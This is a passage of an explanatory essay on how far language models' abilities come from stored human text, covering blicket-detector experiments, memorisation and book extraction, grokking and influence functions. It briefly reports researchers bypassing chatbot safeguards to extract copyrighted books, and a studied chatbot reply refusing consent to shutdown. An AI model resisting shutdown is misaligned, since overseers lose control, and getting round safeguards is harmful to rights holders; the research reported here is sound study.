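More recent models still do poorly on some versions. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains 14,000 household problems in which a model must name both an object and the part of it that would do the job, such as the tip of a key for opening a sealed box. On average, ten models named the right object 51% of the time, and both the right object and the right part 19% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 18%, even though it had generated the problems and the answer key. Its answers differed from its own key about four times in five, perhaps because many of the problems have several sensible solutions, or because it is much easier to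 invent a problem around a known answer than to solve one. These scores are therefore poor evidence of a gap between models and people.

### The blicket detector

A blicket detector is a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Psychologists invented both the machine and the word so that nobody would already know how the machine works. In some versions any one blicket lights up the machine, and in others it takes a combination. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

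Yiu and colleagues report that four-year-olds who could play freely with a virtual detector worked out which blocks, called blickets, activated it. The researchers then described the tests the children had run to ChatGPT and to Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and the models failed to infer the right rule. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that causal reasoning was LaMDA's weakest area, and suggests that this kind of learning may require exploring the real world and can't come from language alone.

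The 2023 results don't establish this, partly because the children chose their own tests while the models were only given written descriptions of them. Yiu and colleagues also tried two reinforcement learning programs, which do act and learn from the results. These performed poorly too, even after training on every type of rule, so a lack of contact with the world can't be the whole explanation.

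Yiu and Gopnik later helped run a version in which models could explore. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) renamed the objects "nexioms" and let adults and models test any combination of the four objects for as long as they liked. There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, giving 32 hypotheses. The team measured the information from each test as log₂(*N* before ÷ *N* after), where *N* is the number of hypotheses still consistent with the results. A test with two outcomes can't be guaranteed to eliminate more than half the hypotheses, so no strategy can guarantee getting from 32 to one in fewer than five tests.

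The rule that requires all the nexioms is harder to discover. If any nexiom is enough, an object that starts the machine by itself must be one. If the machine needs two, every object fails alone and the learner has to try combinations. These are the numbers of trials in which people and models identified both the rule and the exact objects:

| | All nexioms needed | Any nexiom will do |
|---|---|---|
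| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. When it solved the harder one, it used an average of 10.4 tests, versus 11.2 for adults who solved it. Its lead is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because the 24 trials covered only six arrangements of nexioms, each repeated four times. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models stay below the "top" humans on the harder rule, but no model could have beaten that group because they define it as people with perfect scores.

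The best model in the study therefore matches adults, but most of the others still do worse on the harder rule. The study did not test children, who may be harder for the models to match. According to *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), earlier work found that children with enough evidence handle both rules equally well. Adults tend to assume that any one object is enough on its own. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language-model agents showed the same bias as adults. The models may have picked it up from adults' writing, in which case they inherited a human mistake along with human knowledge.

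GPT-5 probably got the strategy it used in these trials, testing objects separately and then in combination, from text. It may even have read about blicket detectors, since Yiu and colleagues found that some earlier models cited the published experiments in their answers. But it could not have learned from text which two objects would start this particular machine. It found that out from the results of its own tests, so that knowledge counts as individually learned under the source test.

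The same study supports what Gopnik says about people. Some adults only watched another participant's tests, so they had the same evidence as the person who ran them. Under the harder rule, 45% of those who watched identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who ran the tests themselves. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% identified the right objects.

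### Does success show that imitation is enough?

Yiu and colleagues suggest using language models to study which abilities a learner can develop through imitation. If a model trained only on text can do something, such as write grammatical sentences, this suggests that imitation is enough to learn it. If the model can't do it, the ability may require contact with the world.

This reasoning assumes that the model only imitates. A detective who solves a case from witness statements hasn't imitated the witnesses, although every fact came from them. If training leads a model to make inferences of its own, its success shows that text and inference together are enough. Failure is even harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 didn't identify a wig as a possible replacement for a broom, but GPT-4o did, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to GPT-3.5's own limits rather than the limits of what a learner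 can get from human-made data. The theory also risks being unfalsifiable, because researchers could treat every failure as a limit of imitation and every success as proof that the task only needed imitation.

Part of the problem is that the paper defines imitation both as learning from other minds and by how far the learner goes beyond what it has been given. Under the second definition, imitators interpolate, which means they apply existing knowledge to similar cases, while innovators extrapolate to new kinds of cases. For example, someone who has used a short ladder is interpolating when they infer that a taller one will reach a higher shelf.

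The definitions often give different results. Someone who estimates the noon temperature from readings taken at eleven and one is interpolating, but from observations of the world. A mathematician who derives a surprising theorem from published axioms may go far beyond the texts without observing anything.

If "imitation" refers only to where a capacity came from, the argument works. It then follows that material people produced is enough for a learner to acquire any capacity a text-trained model has, which is a modest conclusion but still worth knowing. GPT-4o usually recognised that a saucepan could drive in a nail, so a learner evidently doesn't have to lift a saucepan to know this.

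### Is next-token training imitation?

Yiu and colleagues cite Tomasello for the idea that imitation means reproducing the features or strategies of someone's behaviour. But Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner held that imitative learning also requires the learner to understand what the other person is trying to achieve. Children often do understand this, and they copy what a demonstrator meant to do, leaving out the slips and failed attempts.

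Next-token training doesn't filter out writers' mistakes. If a writer misspells a word, the training program penalises the model for giving too little probability to the misspelling. The procedure doesn't take into account what the writer intended, so it isn't imitative learning in Tomasello's sense.

A trained model may still represent people's aims. Knowing what a half-written program is for makes it easier to continue, and training favours anything that improves prediction. Yiu and colleagues say that human imitation depends on goals and causes from an early age, while a model's imitation can be described as an abstract mapping from one pattern to another. They want to find out whether models' imitation also depends on goals and causes.

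In one respect, next-token training resembles emulation, in which an animal sees a result and finds its own way to reach it. A corpus mostly contains finished writing, such as a published proof without the abandoned attempts, so the model has to develop its own internal way of producing the same text. But the animal can reach the result by different movements, whereas training penalizes the model for mispredicting any token in the text.

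Pretraining best fits a looser, technical sense of imitation that engineers call "behaviour cloning", in which they train a system to give the same output that a demonstrator gave in the same situation. In pretraining, the demonstrators are writers. The method doesn't restrict *how* the system matches them, so we can't tell whether a model merely imitates just from knowing that developers trained it to imitate.

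### Models that generalise, act and earn rewards

Even defenders of the cultural technology view think models could do more than repeat what someone already knows. Farrell and colleagues suggest that models could help find patterns "invisible to any particular human" across human writing and images. But they deny that current models are intelligent agents that seek out the truth.

Cowen pressed Gopnik on this in their interview, saying that reasoning models prove theorems and that AI makes a new discovery, often a minor one, almost every day. Gopnik replied that reasoning models work the same way as other language models. She said the web contains many step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, and the models find a statistical pattern in those steps and reproduce it in a new context.

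Her answer leaves out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes a model more likely to repeat steps that lead to correct answers, even if no one has written anything like them. Farrell and colleagues discuss rewards mainly in terms of human raters, and Yiu and colleagues say that human feedback may be a form of cultural transmission. This is convincing for ratings but much less so for rewards based on running the model's code to check whether it works. Shalizi concedes in a footnote that training can aim at something other than the distribution of the corpus. Researchers still dispute how much reward training adds to what a base model can do.

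When Cowen said that GPT-5 could outperform a good lawyer on a typical query, Gopnik asked him, "Who knows more, you or the UC Berkeley library?" The library is a good comparison for stored knowledge. But Cowen also described writing an economics problem that nobody had seen before and finding that the model beat most human economists at it, and a library can't solve a new problem. Gopnik asked whether the model would come up with a new insight about economics or just use the existing apparatus. Cowen was talking about new answers, while Gopnik was asking for a new method, which is a reasonable standard but one that most human economists wouldn't meet either.

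Gopnik said she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something new about the world that nobody around them knew. Cowen thought they already did this in biology. She remained sceptical, and pointed to the gap between language models and robots, which, like two-year-olds, have to get their data from the real world. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system could in principle seek the truth as people do, but thought all existing systems were very far from doing so.

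New mathematical proofs don't meet Gopnik's standard, however important they are, because a proof doesn't require an experiment. GPT-5's work with the nexiom machine partly meets it. The model chose tests and learned something it couldn't have read, but the machine was simulated and the experimenters already knew the answer.

In 2026 Gopnik still held much the same view. An announcement of one of her talks, HowTheLightGetsIn's *human minds are not machines*, describes large models as a cultural technology that summarises what people have produced, and describes people as explorers who learn by "experimenting, playing, and caring". In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) used stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child to explain what she thinks AI still can't do.

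### Other ways to see models as culture

Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, calls this view "Gopnikism" and sets out three alternatives. One is interactionism, which builds on the work of the anthropologist Dan Sperber and focuses on how people receive what models produce. People reshape stories and beliefs as they pass them on, so a model's effect on culture depends on how readers interpret its output. Some researchers worry that people, though good at spotting others' attempts to mislead them, are worse at noticing plausible errors in text produced without any intention.

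Structuralists such as Leif Weatherby, who wrote *Language Machines*, think the most important properties of language don't depend on the world it describes or on what its speakers intend. In their view, a model that generates language is generating culture. They don't see a model's lack of contact with the world as a defect, and they draw no sharp line between discovering knowledge and passing it on.

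The third alternative comes from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who describe what chatbots do as role play. A person playing Twenty Questions picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. A model doesn't have to pick one at the start. Many objects can remain possible until the model has to name one, and it then chooses one that fits its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues think the same happens with characters. The corpus contains a huge number of personalities and plots, and the conversation gradually narrows down which of them the model is acting out.

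## How much of a model's ability is stored text?

The simplest thing a model can inherit from its corpus is a copy of some of the text. If a model recites a page of a novel, its weights must hold that page in some form. This is memorisation, which means storing specific training examples so that the model can reproduce or recognise them. Generalisation means performing correctly on cases not in the training data.

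### Measuring memorisation

Researchers usually measure memorisation by extraction. They take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with the other 50. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability of an exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each of those 50 tokens. A model that gives every correct token a 90% chance will get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). The team counts a passage as extracted if the probability of an exact continuation is at least 0.1%.

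A match between a model's output and an existing text is weak evidence of memorization if the text is short or easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* by searching for short prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence. This method got Llama 2 13B to produce hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take, but it worked equally well for a remark basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

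Their remedy is to run the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose corpus is public, and 5,000 from after it. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was text the model could predict without having seen it. With 50 tokens to produce, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one match among the newer passages turned out to be in the training data. Exact matching can also miss memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing small differences in wording raised the same model's extraction rate on Wikipedia from 1.42% to 2.57%.

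Extraction doesn't show whether the model needed that particular document. Counterfactual memorisation does, and it amounts to the removal test applied to a single training example *x*:

mem(*x*) = average performance on *x* of models trained with *x* − average performance on *x* of models trained without it

Feldman (2019) introduced the idea in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* for programs that sort examples into classes. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) extended it to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, to compare models that had seen a document with models that hadn't. They measured accuracy as the share of tokens a model predicted correctly. A press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy on that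 text by 65 percentage points. A notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the dataset contained many nearly identical notices about other companies. A model may recite that kind of text easily, but it would still do so if any one of the notices were left out of its training data.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation using compression. A model that predicts a passage well can encode it in few bits. The code length is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the whole passage. This is the training penalty added up over the passage and measured in bits. The team compares the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. If the reference model needs 200 bits for a passage and the model under test needs 150, the tested model has memorised 50 bits about that passage.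 This method allows for text that a model could work out. For example, a model that can write out 2¹⁰⁰ in full may have calculated the digits rather than stored them.

### The storage sum

Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens to measure how much a model can store. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can only predict them better than chance by storing them. With more strings, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each parameter raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

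At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters, such as the smaller version of Llama 3, can hold

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 bits ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes.

Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 60 terabytes of plain text, nearly 17,000 times what the model can hold. Morris and colleagues put the corpus at only about 7 terabytes on disk, which is still nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. That capacity averages about one bit for every 500 training tokens.

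The 3.6-bit figure is uncertain. The models in that experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating 400-fold. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar test with random labels. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), earlier estimates run from 2 to 4 bits. The corpus would not fit in the model at any of these values.

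The calculation therefore rules out a model that keeps its whole corpus and looks up the answers, as the imaginary machine Blockhead would. But a model could still store a great deal. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so at one byte per character 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 13,000 books of that length, and many more with good compression. The calculation also doesn't show how much of a model's usefulness depends on stored passages. People ask a lot of common questions, and a modest store of facts and standard solutions might cover many of them.

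Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, after carefully removing duplicates. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about each passage and got better at predicting new ones. One possible explanation they mention is that a model without room for separate passages has to save space by using what the passages have in common. With enough text, the model completed training passages about as often as passages it had never seen. They concluded that in this setting generalisation accounted for all the successful extraction of training text.

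### Whole books

Commercial corpora are less tidy, and popular text may occur in them many times. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 openly available models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated the whole text almost exactly, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

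Such cases are easy to miss in averages, since only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages were extractable from the same model. Repetition probably explains part of the difference between books, because famous books and quotations appear in many places online. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, could still complete passages from the King James Bible and from a Barack Obama speech quoted in one of the test books. Model size also matters, as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised much less than the larger one.

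Commercial chatbots can also reproduce books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on the same Harry Potter book. They recovered 76.8% of it from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. After bypassing the safeguards on the other two, they recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures aren't a ranking. Across 11 copyrighted books, most of their experiments recovered 10% or less.

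A model can also store text that nobody could extract in practice. In their study of first principles, Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage the model couldn't have seen. By this standard, the 70-billion-parameter model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorised passages could take several times the age of the universe to produce, even at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues now reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that the model has memorised and can realistically reproduce.

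Some claims overstate how much of a book a model has stored. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models given extra training on an author's work could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the paper counted any match of five consecutive words, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The experimenters also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contained, using prompts with detailed plot summaries, so many short matches could have come from the prompts or from chance. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are real.

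Cooper and colleagues criticise Morris and colleagues' finding that generalisation can explain extraction. They argue that some of the supposedly unseen passages in such studies had near-copies in the training data, which would make memorisation look like generalisation. The two sets of results are still compatible, because a model may store almost nothing about an average web page and nearly all of a book that appears many times in its training data.

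### Why a good learner stores rare cases

Feldman argues that a learner sometimes needs to memorise, so memorisation is not always a defect that better training could remove. Suppose a program learns to label photographs from 50,000 examples. Some kinds of subject are common, but many appear only once, such as a rare bird seen from behind. If nothing in the other photographs indicates the right label for that bird, the program must either memorise that photograph or mislabel it.

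Storing the bird's label will probably help later if the bird makes up about one photograph in 50,000, but it is useless if the bird will practically never turn up again. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the program has to store some useless labels to avoid missing useful ones.

Feldman considered a distribution in which the second most common kind of example is half as frequent as the first, the third is one third as frequent as the first, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. He calculated that a program that fails to fit these would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible program, which is around 15% in his example.

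Although this theory is about classification, not writing, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports support for it from experiments with images and language. The survey also warns that memorising can do harm when many examples are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorising rare cases can help a model handle new combinations of them.

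Much of what people want from a language model is of this kind. The name of a small town's mayor doesn't follow from any general rule, so a model or a person who gives it correctly without looking it up must have memorized it. Such knowledge counts as inherited under all four tests.

### From storing answers to computing them

Arithmetic is different, because one rule can replace a whole table of answers. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks sometimes switch abruptly from memorized answers to a rule. On simple algorithmic tasks, the networks' accuracy on unseen cases often rose sharply long after they had learned the training cases perfectly. The researchers called this "grokking".

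*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what one such network had learned. Its task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and the count starts again after 112. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 55 comes after 54.

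It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, much as a pupil would who had learned a list of sums by heart. The training program kept going through the same pairs. After about 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. By then the network was using a method that amounts to turning a pointer around a circle:

1. It converts each number into an angle. If a full turn is 113 steps, 55 is 55/113 of a turn and 71 is 71/113. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
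2. It adds the angles with the identities taught in school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The result is 126/113 of a turn, which points the same way as 13/113.
3. It gives every possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the pointer. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when they line up, so 13 gets the highest score.

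With a single circle, the scores would be too close together, since 14 would get 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves the pointer by 14/113 of a turn on one circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. The right answer scores 1 on each circle, for a total of 5. If the circles count equally, the total for 14 is about −2.

To check this explanation, the researchers removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, and the network's performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, performance improved slightly.

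They also found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circular method while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped when the network got rid of the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this last step to weight decay, a common part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, and they saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar pressure. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, one explanation is that the general method and the memorised table compete, and the general method works with smaller weights. This theory correctly predicted that the network would go back to memorising if training continued on far fewer examples, because a short table then needs smaller weights than the general method.

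*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to understanding a principle. In the terms that Tennie and colleagues use for apes, the circular method is a latent solution, because the network reinvented it without any examples of its use. The trigonometry is centuries old, so it fails the novelty test. But the experiment shows that a network trained only to match given answers can learn to compute them by a method that appears nowhere in its training data.

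It's less clear how often this happens in a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks. But Nanda and colleagues' network had one task with a simple exact rule, and it trained on the same pairs thousands of times. A language model typically trains on each document only once or a few times, among a vast number of others.

### Has the model seen the question before?

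Nanda and colleagues knew which pairs were new because they had chosen all the training data. Most people who test a language model can't be so sure. They often use benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing models. Many benchmarks are available online, so the problems and even the answers may end up in the corpus, which researchers call contamination. A high score on a contaminated benchmark may show only that the model remembers the answers.

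Researchers can guard against memorized answers by writing new problems of the same kind. Gjerde and colleagues did this for puzzles about replacing a missing tool, and GPT-4o still scored within a few points of adults, so it can't have relied only on remembering the published puzzles. But new problems may still resemble old ones, and once published they can enter the next model's training data.

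Testers can also change a familiar task's rules. For example, 27 + 46 is 73 in base ten but 74 in base nine, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. A model that answers 73 to both has probably relied on familiar sums. But a lower score in base nine doesn't prove that the model memorised its base-ten answers. People who understand carrying would also make more mistakes in base nine, because they have had less practice with it.

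Another approach is to keep the procedure the same and vary how common the answer is. In the cipher experiments, GPT-4 depended heavily on the answer being common, and later models did so less. Even a strong preference for common answers needn't mean that a model has memorised the solutions. A person who can't make out a letter in a handwritten note will also guess the more common word, and will usually be right.

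### Separating memory from reasoning in the weights

Tests of this kind use only a model's answers. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues instead tried to find and remove the parts of the weights that hold memorised text.

Their method measures curvature, which is how steeply a model's average prediction penalty rises when its weights are nudged in a particular direction. If the penalty rises steeply, many kinds of text depend on that direction. A memorised passage tends to depend on directions of its own. A nudge there would ruin the model's recall of that passage but hardly affect anything else, so the penalty averaged over about 20 million tokens would barely rise, and the direction would look almost flat. The researchers removed the flattest directions from parts of three layers of OLMo 2 7B, a relatively small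 open model, and kept the steep ones.

The edited model could reproduce only 3.4% of a set of training passages exactly, down from 99.9%. It did much better on other tasks:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
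| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model worked out 80 and 160, then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model still set up the problem correctly and wrote the same steps, but it got the final sum wrong, giving 220.

The model lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Its accuracy hardly changed on countries' largest cities but fell by 78% on companies' chief executives. This is roughly what we would expect from Feldman's argument, because a fact that few documents mention has to be stored as a separate case.

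The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised its sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised directions that are used for little else. The second explanation is plausible given the clock network, whose circular method was a general rule for addition. In a language model, a mechanism used only for addition would matter to a small fraction of the text, so it would look nearly flat too. The edit separates widely used parts of the weights from narrowly used ones, which is not quite the same as separating computation from memory.

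The edited model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so the edit removed more than recitation. Nobody has shown that the largest current models divide up in the same way. In image generators, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a related measure, based on changing the image instead of the weights, can indicate that a model has started memorising. But it couldn't be used to determine how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

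Removing most of OLMo 2 7B's capacity to recite text left its logical reasoning almost unchanged, which suggests that, in this model at least, not every ability is recitation. The reasoning may still have come from human text, since a model can learn a general way of reasoning from thousands of written arguments without memorizing any of them.

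## Can a capacity be traced to the documents behind it?

Even if a model isn't reciting when it reasons, it may have learned to reason from particular texts. Researchers use training data attribution to look for these texts by estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. If researchers could list the documents behind a capacity, they could read them to check whether people had already worked it out, as the source test requires.

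### Matching the words

One approach is to search the corpus for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this across trillions of training tokens. It uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For each word in an answer, the tool finds the longest passage starting at that word that also occurs in the corpus, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the matches for a short biography of Celine Dion include "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

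A match between an answer and a training document doesn't show that the model needed that document, and documents can also influence an answer without sharing its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. The search would fail in the same way if a model had learned a method and applied it with its own variable names.

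*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which traces how the training data shaped the model's behaviour. Text matching is useful for corroborative attribution, but deciding whether a capacity is inherited requires contributive attribution.

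### Removing one document

The most direct way to measure a document's contribution is leave-one-out retraining. The developer trains a model, removes one document from the training data, trains again from scratch, and compares the two models' behaviour. Counterfactual memorisation uses the same comparison, but only for performance on the removed document itself.

Leave-one-out is expensive because the model must be retrained once for every document. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked with a web corpus of 365 million passages in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Leave-one-out would have required 365 million more training runs, and even one run of a large model costs a lot.

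An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly less weight. Statisticians developed the formula in the 1970s.

Consider a "model" with a single weight, θ, which has to predict the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12. Its penalty on each number *z* is ½(θ − *z*)². Training minimises the average penalty by setting θ to the mean, 6. If we remove 12 and retrain, θ becomes 4, so the true effect of removal is a drop of 2. The influence function estimates it as follows:

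1. The gradient of the training example is the slope of its penalty at the current θ. For 12, it is 6 − 12 = −6.
2. The Hessian, *H*, measures how fast the slope of the average penalty changes as θ moves. Here *H* = 1.
3. The rate at which θ moves as 12 gains weight is −*H*⁻¹ × gradient = −1 × (−6) = 6.
4. Each of the four numbers has a weight of ¼ in the average, so removing 12 changes its weight by −¼. The estimated change in θ is 6 × (−¼) = −1.5.

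The estimate is too small because the formula extends a straight line from the current value of θ. As 12 loses weight, the other numbers make up more of the total weight, and each further reduction moves the mean more. With *n* numbers, the true change is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the estimate, so in this simple case the error becomes negligible for large datasets.

Researchers usually want to explain a particular answer, which they call the query, and not the weights themselves. They therefore multiply by the query's gradient as well:

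influence of *z* on query *q* = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the training penalty and ∇ means "gradient of". Dividing the result by the number of training examples estimates how much the penalty on the query would rise if *z* were absent. If the query is the number 3, its gradient is 6 − 3 = 3, and the influence of 12 is 3 × 1 × (−6) = −18. Dividing by four gives an estimate of −4.5. Removing 12 actually changes the penalty by −4, from 4.5 to 0.5. The negative sign means that including 12 made the prediction of 3 worse.

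In a language model, each gradient is a list with one entry per weight. The query's gradient shows how changing each weight would affect the answer's likelihood, and the document's gradient shows how training on that document would move the weights. The inverse Hessian adjusts for curvature by reducing the part of the score that comes from sharply curved directions, where a single document can hardly move the weights, and increasing the part that comes from flat ones.

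### Approximating the formula

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Three common methods replace it with something cheaper:

- Gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out and measures how closely the document's gradient and the query's gradient point in the same direction.
- TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by a random projection that roughly preserves similarities. It then scales down directions that are large for many passages or for every query of the same type, and gives all the gradients the same length so that unusually large ones don't dominate. The compressed gradients for the 365 million passages take up 87 terabytes, but they can serve any number of queries.
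- K-FAC assumes that the model's layers don't interact, and that the signals entering a layer are statistically independent of the error signals coming back to it. This lets it replace each layer's part of the Hessian with two small tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and would need a trillion entries, whereas the two tables have a million each. EK-FAC adds a correction by measuring the curvature again along the main directions.

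### From shared words to shared themes

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest earlier application was to an image model with 300 million weights.

One query was a chatbot's reply refusing to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about subjects like bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential passages shared little wording with the reply but had a similar theme. The top passage was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

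Influence was also spread over many passages, which the team took as evidence that typical behaviour doesn't come from memorising a handful of them. Surprisingly, a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. The team could search only a fraction of the corpus, so it probably missed some passages that were more influential than the ones it found.

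### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to ask whether models reason by retrieving stored answers. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, which had trained on the same data. For each model they chose 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two kinds of mathematics that the model could do reliably:

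- For the smaller model, two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the slope of a line through two points.
- For the larger model, the same slope problems, and solving an equation for *x*.

They then scored 5 million documents from the pretraining corpus, about 2.5 billion tokens, by how much each influenced the model's answer, including its reasoning steps.

The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even when the team counted answers whose steps were in separate documents. The sample did contain steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that ranked below the top 500.

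Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope problem also tended to influence its answers to slope problems with different numbers. This correlation was mostly absent between factual questions, and between control questions that resembled the reasoning problems but required no reasoning. The team attributes most of the correlation to the procedure the problems share and some of it to how the models laid out their steps.

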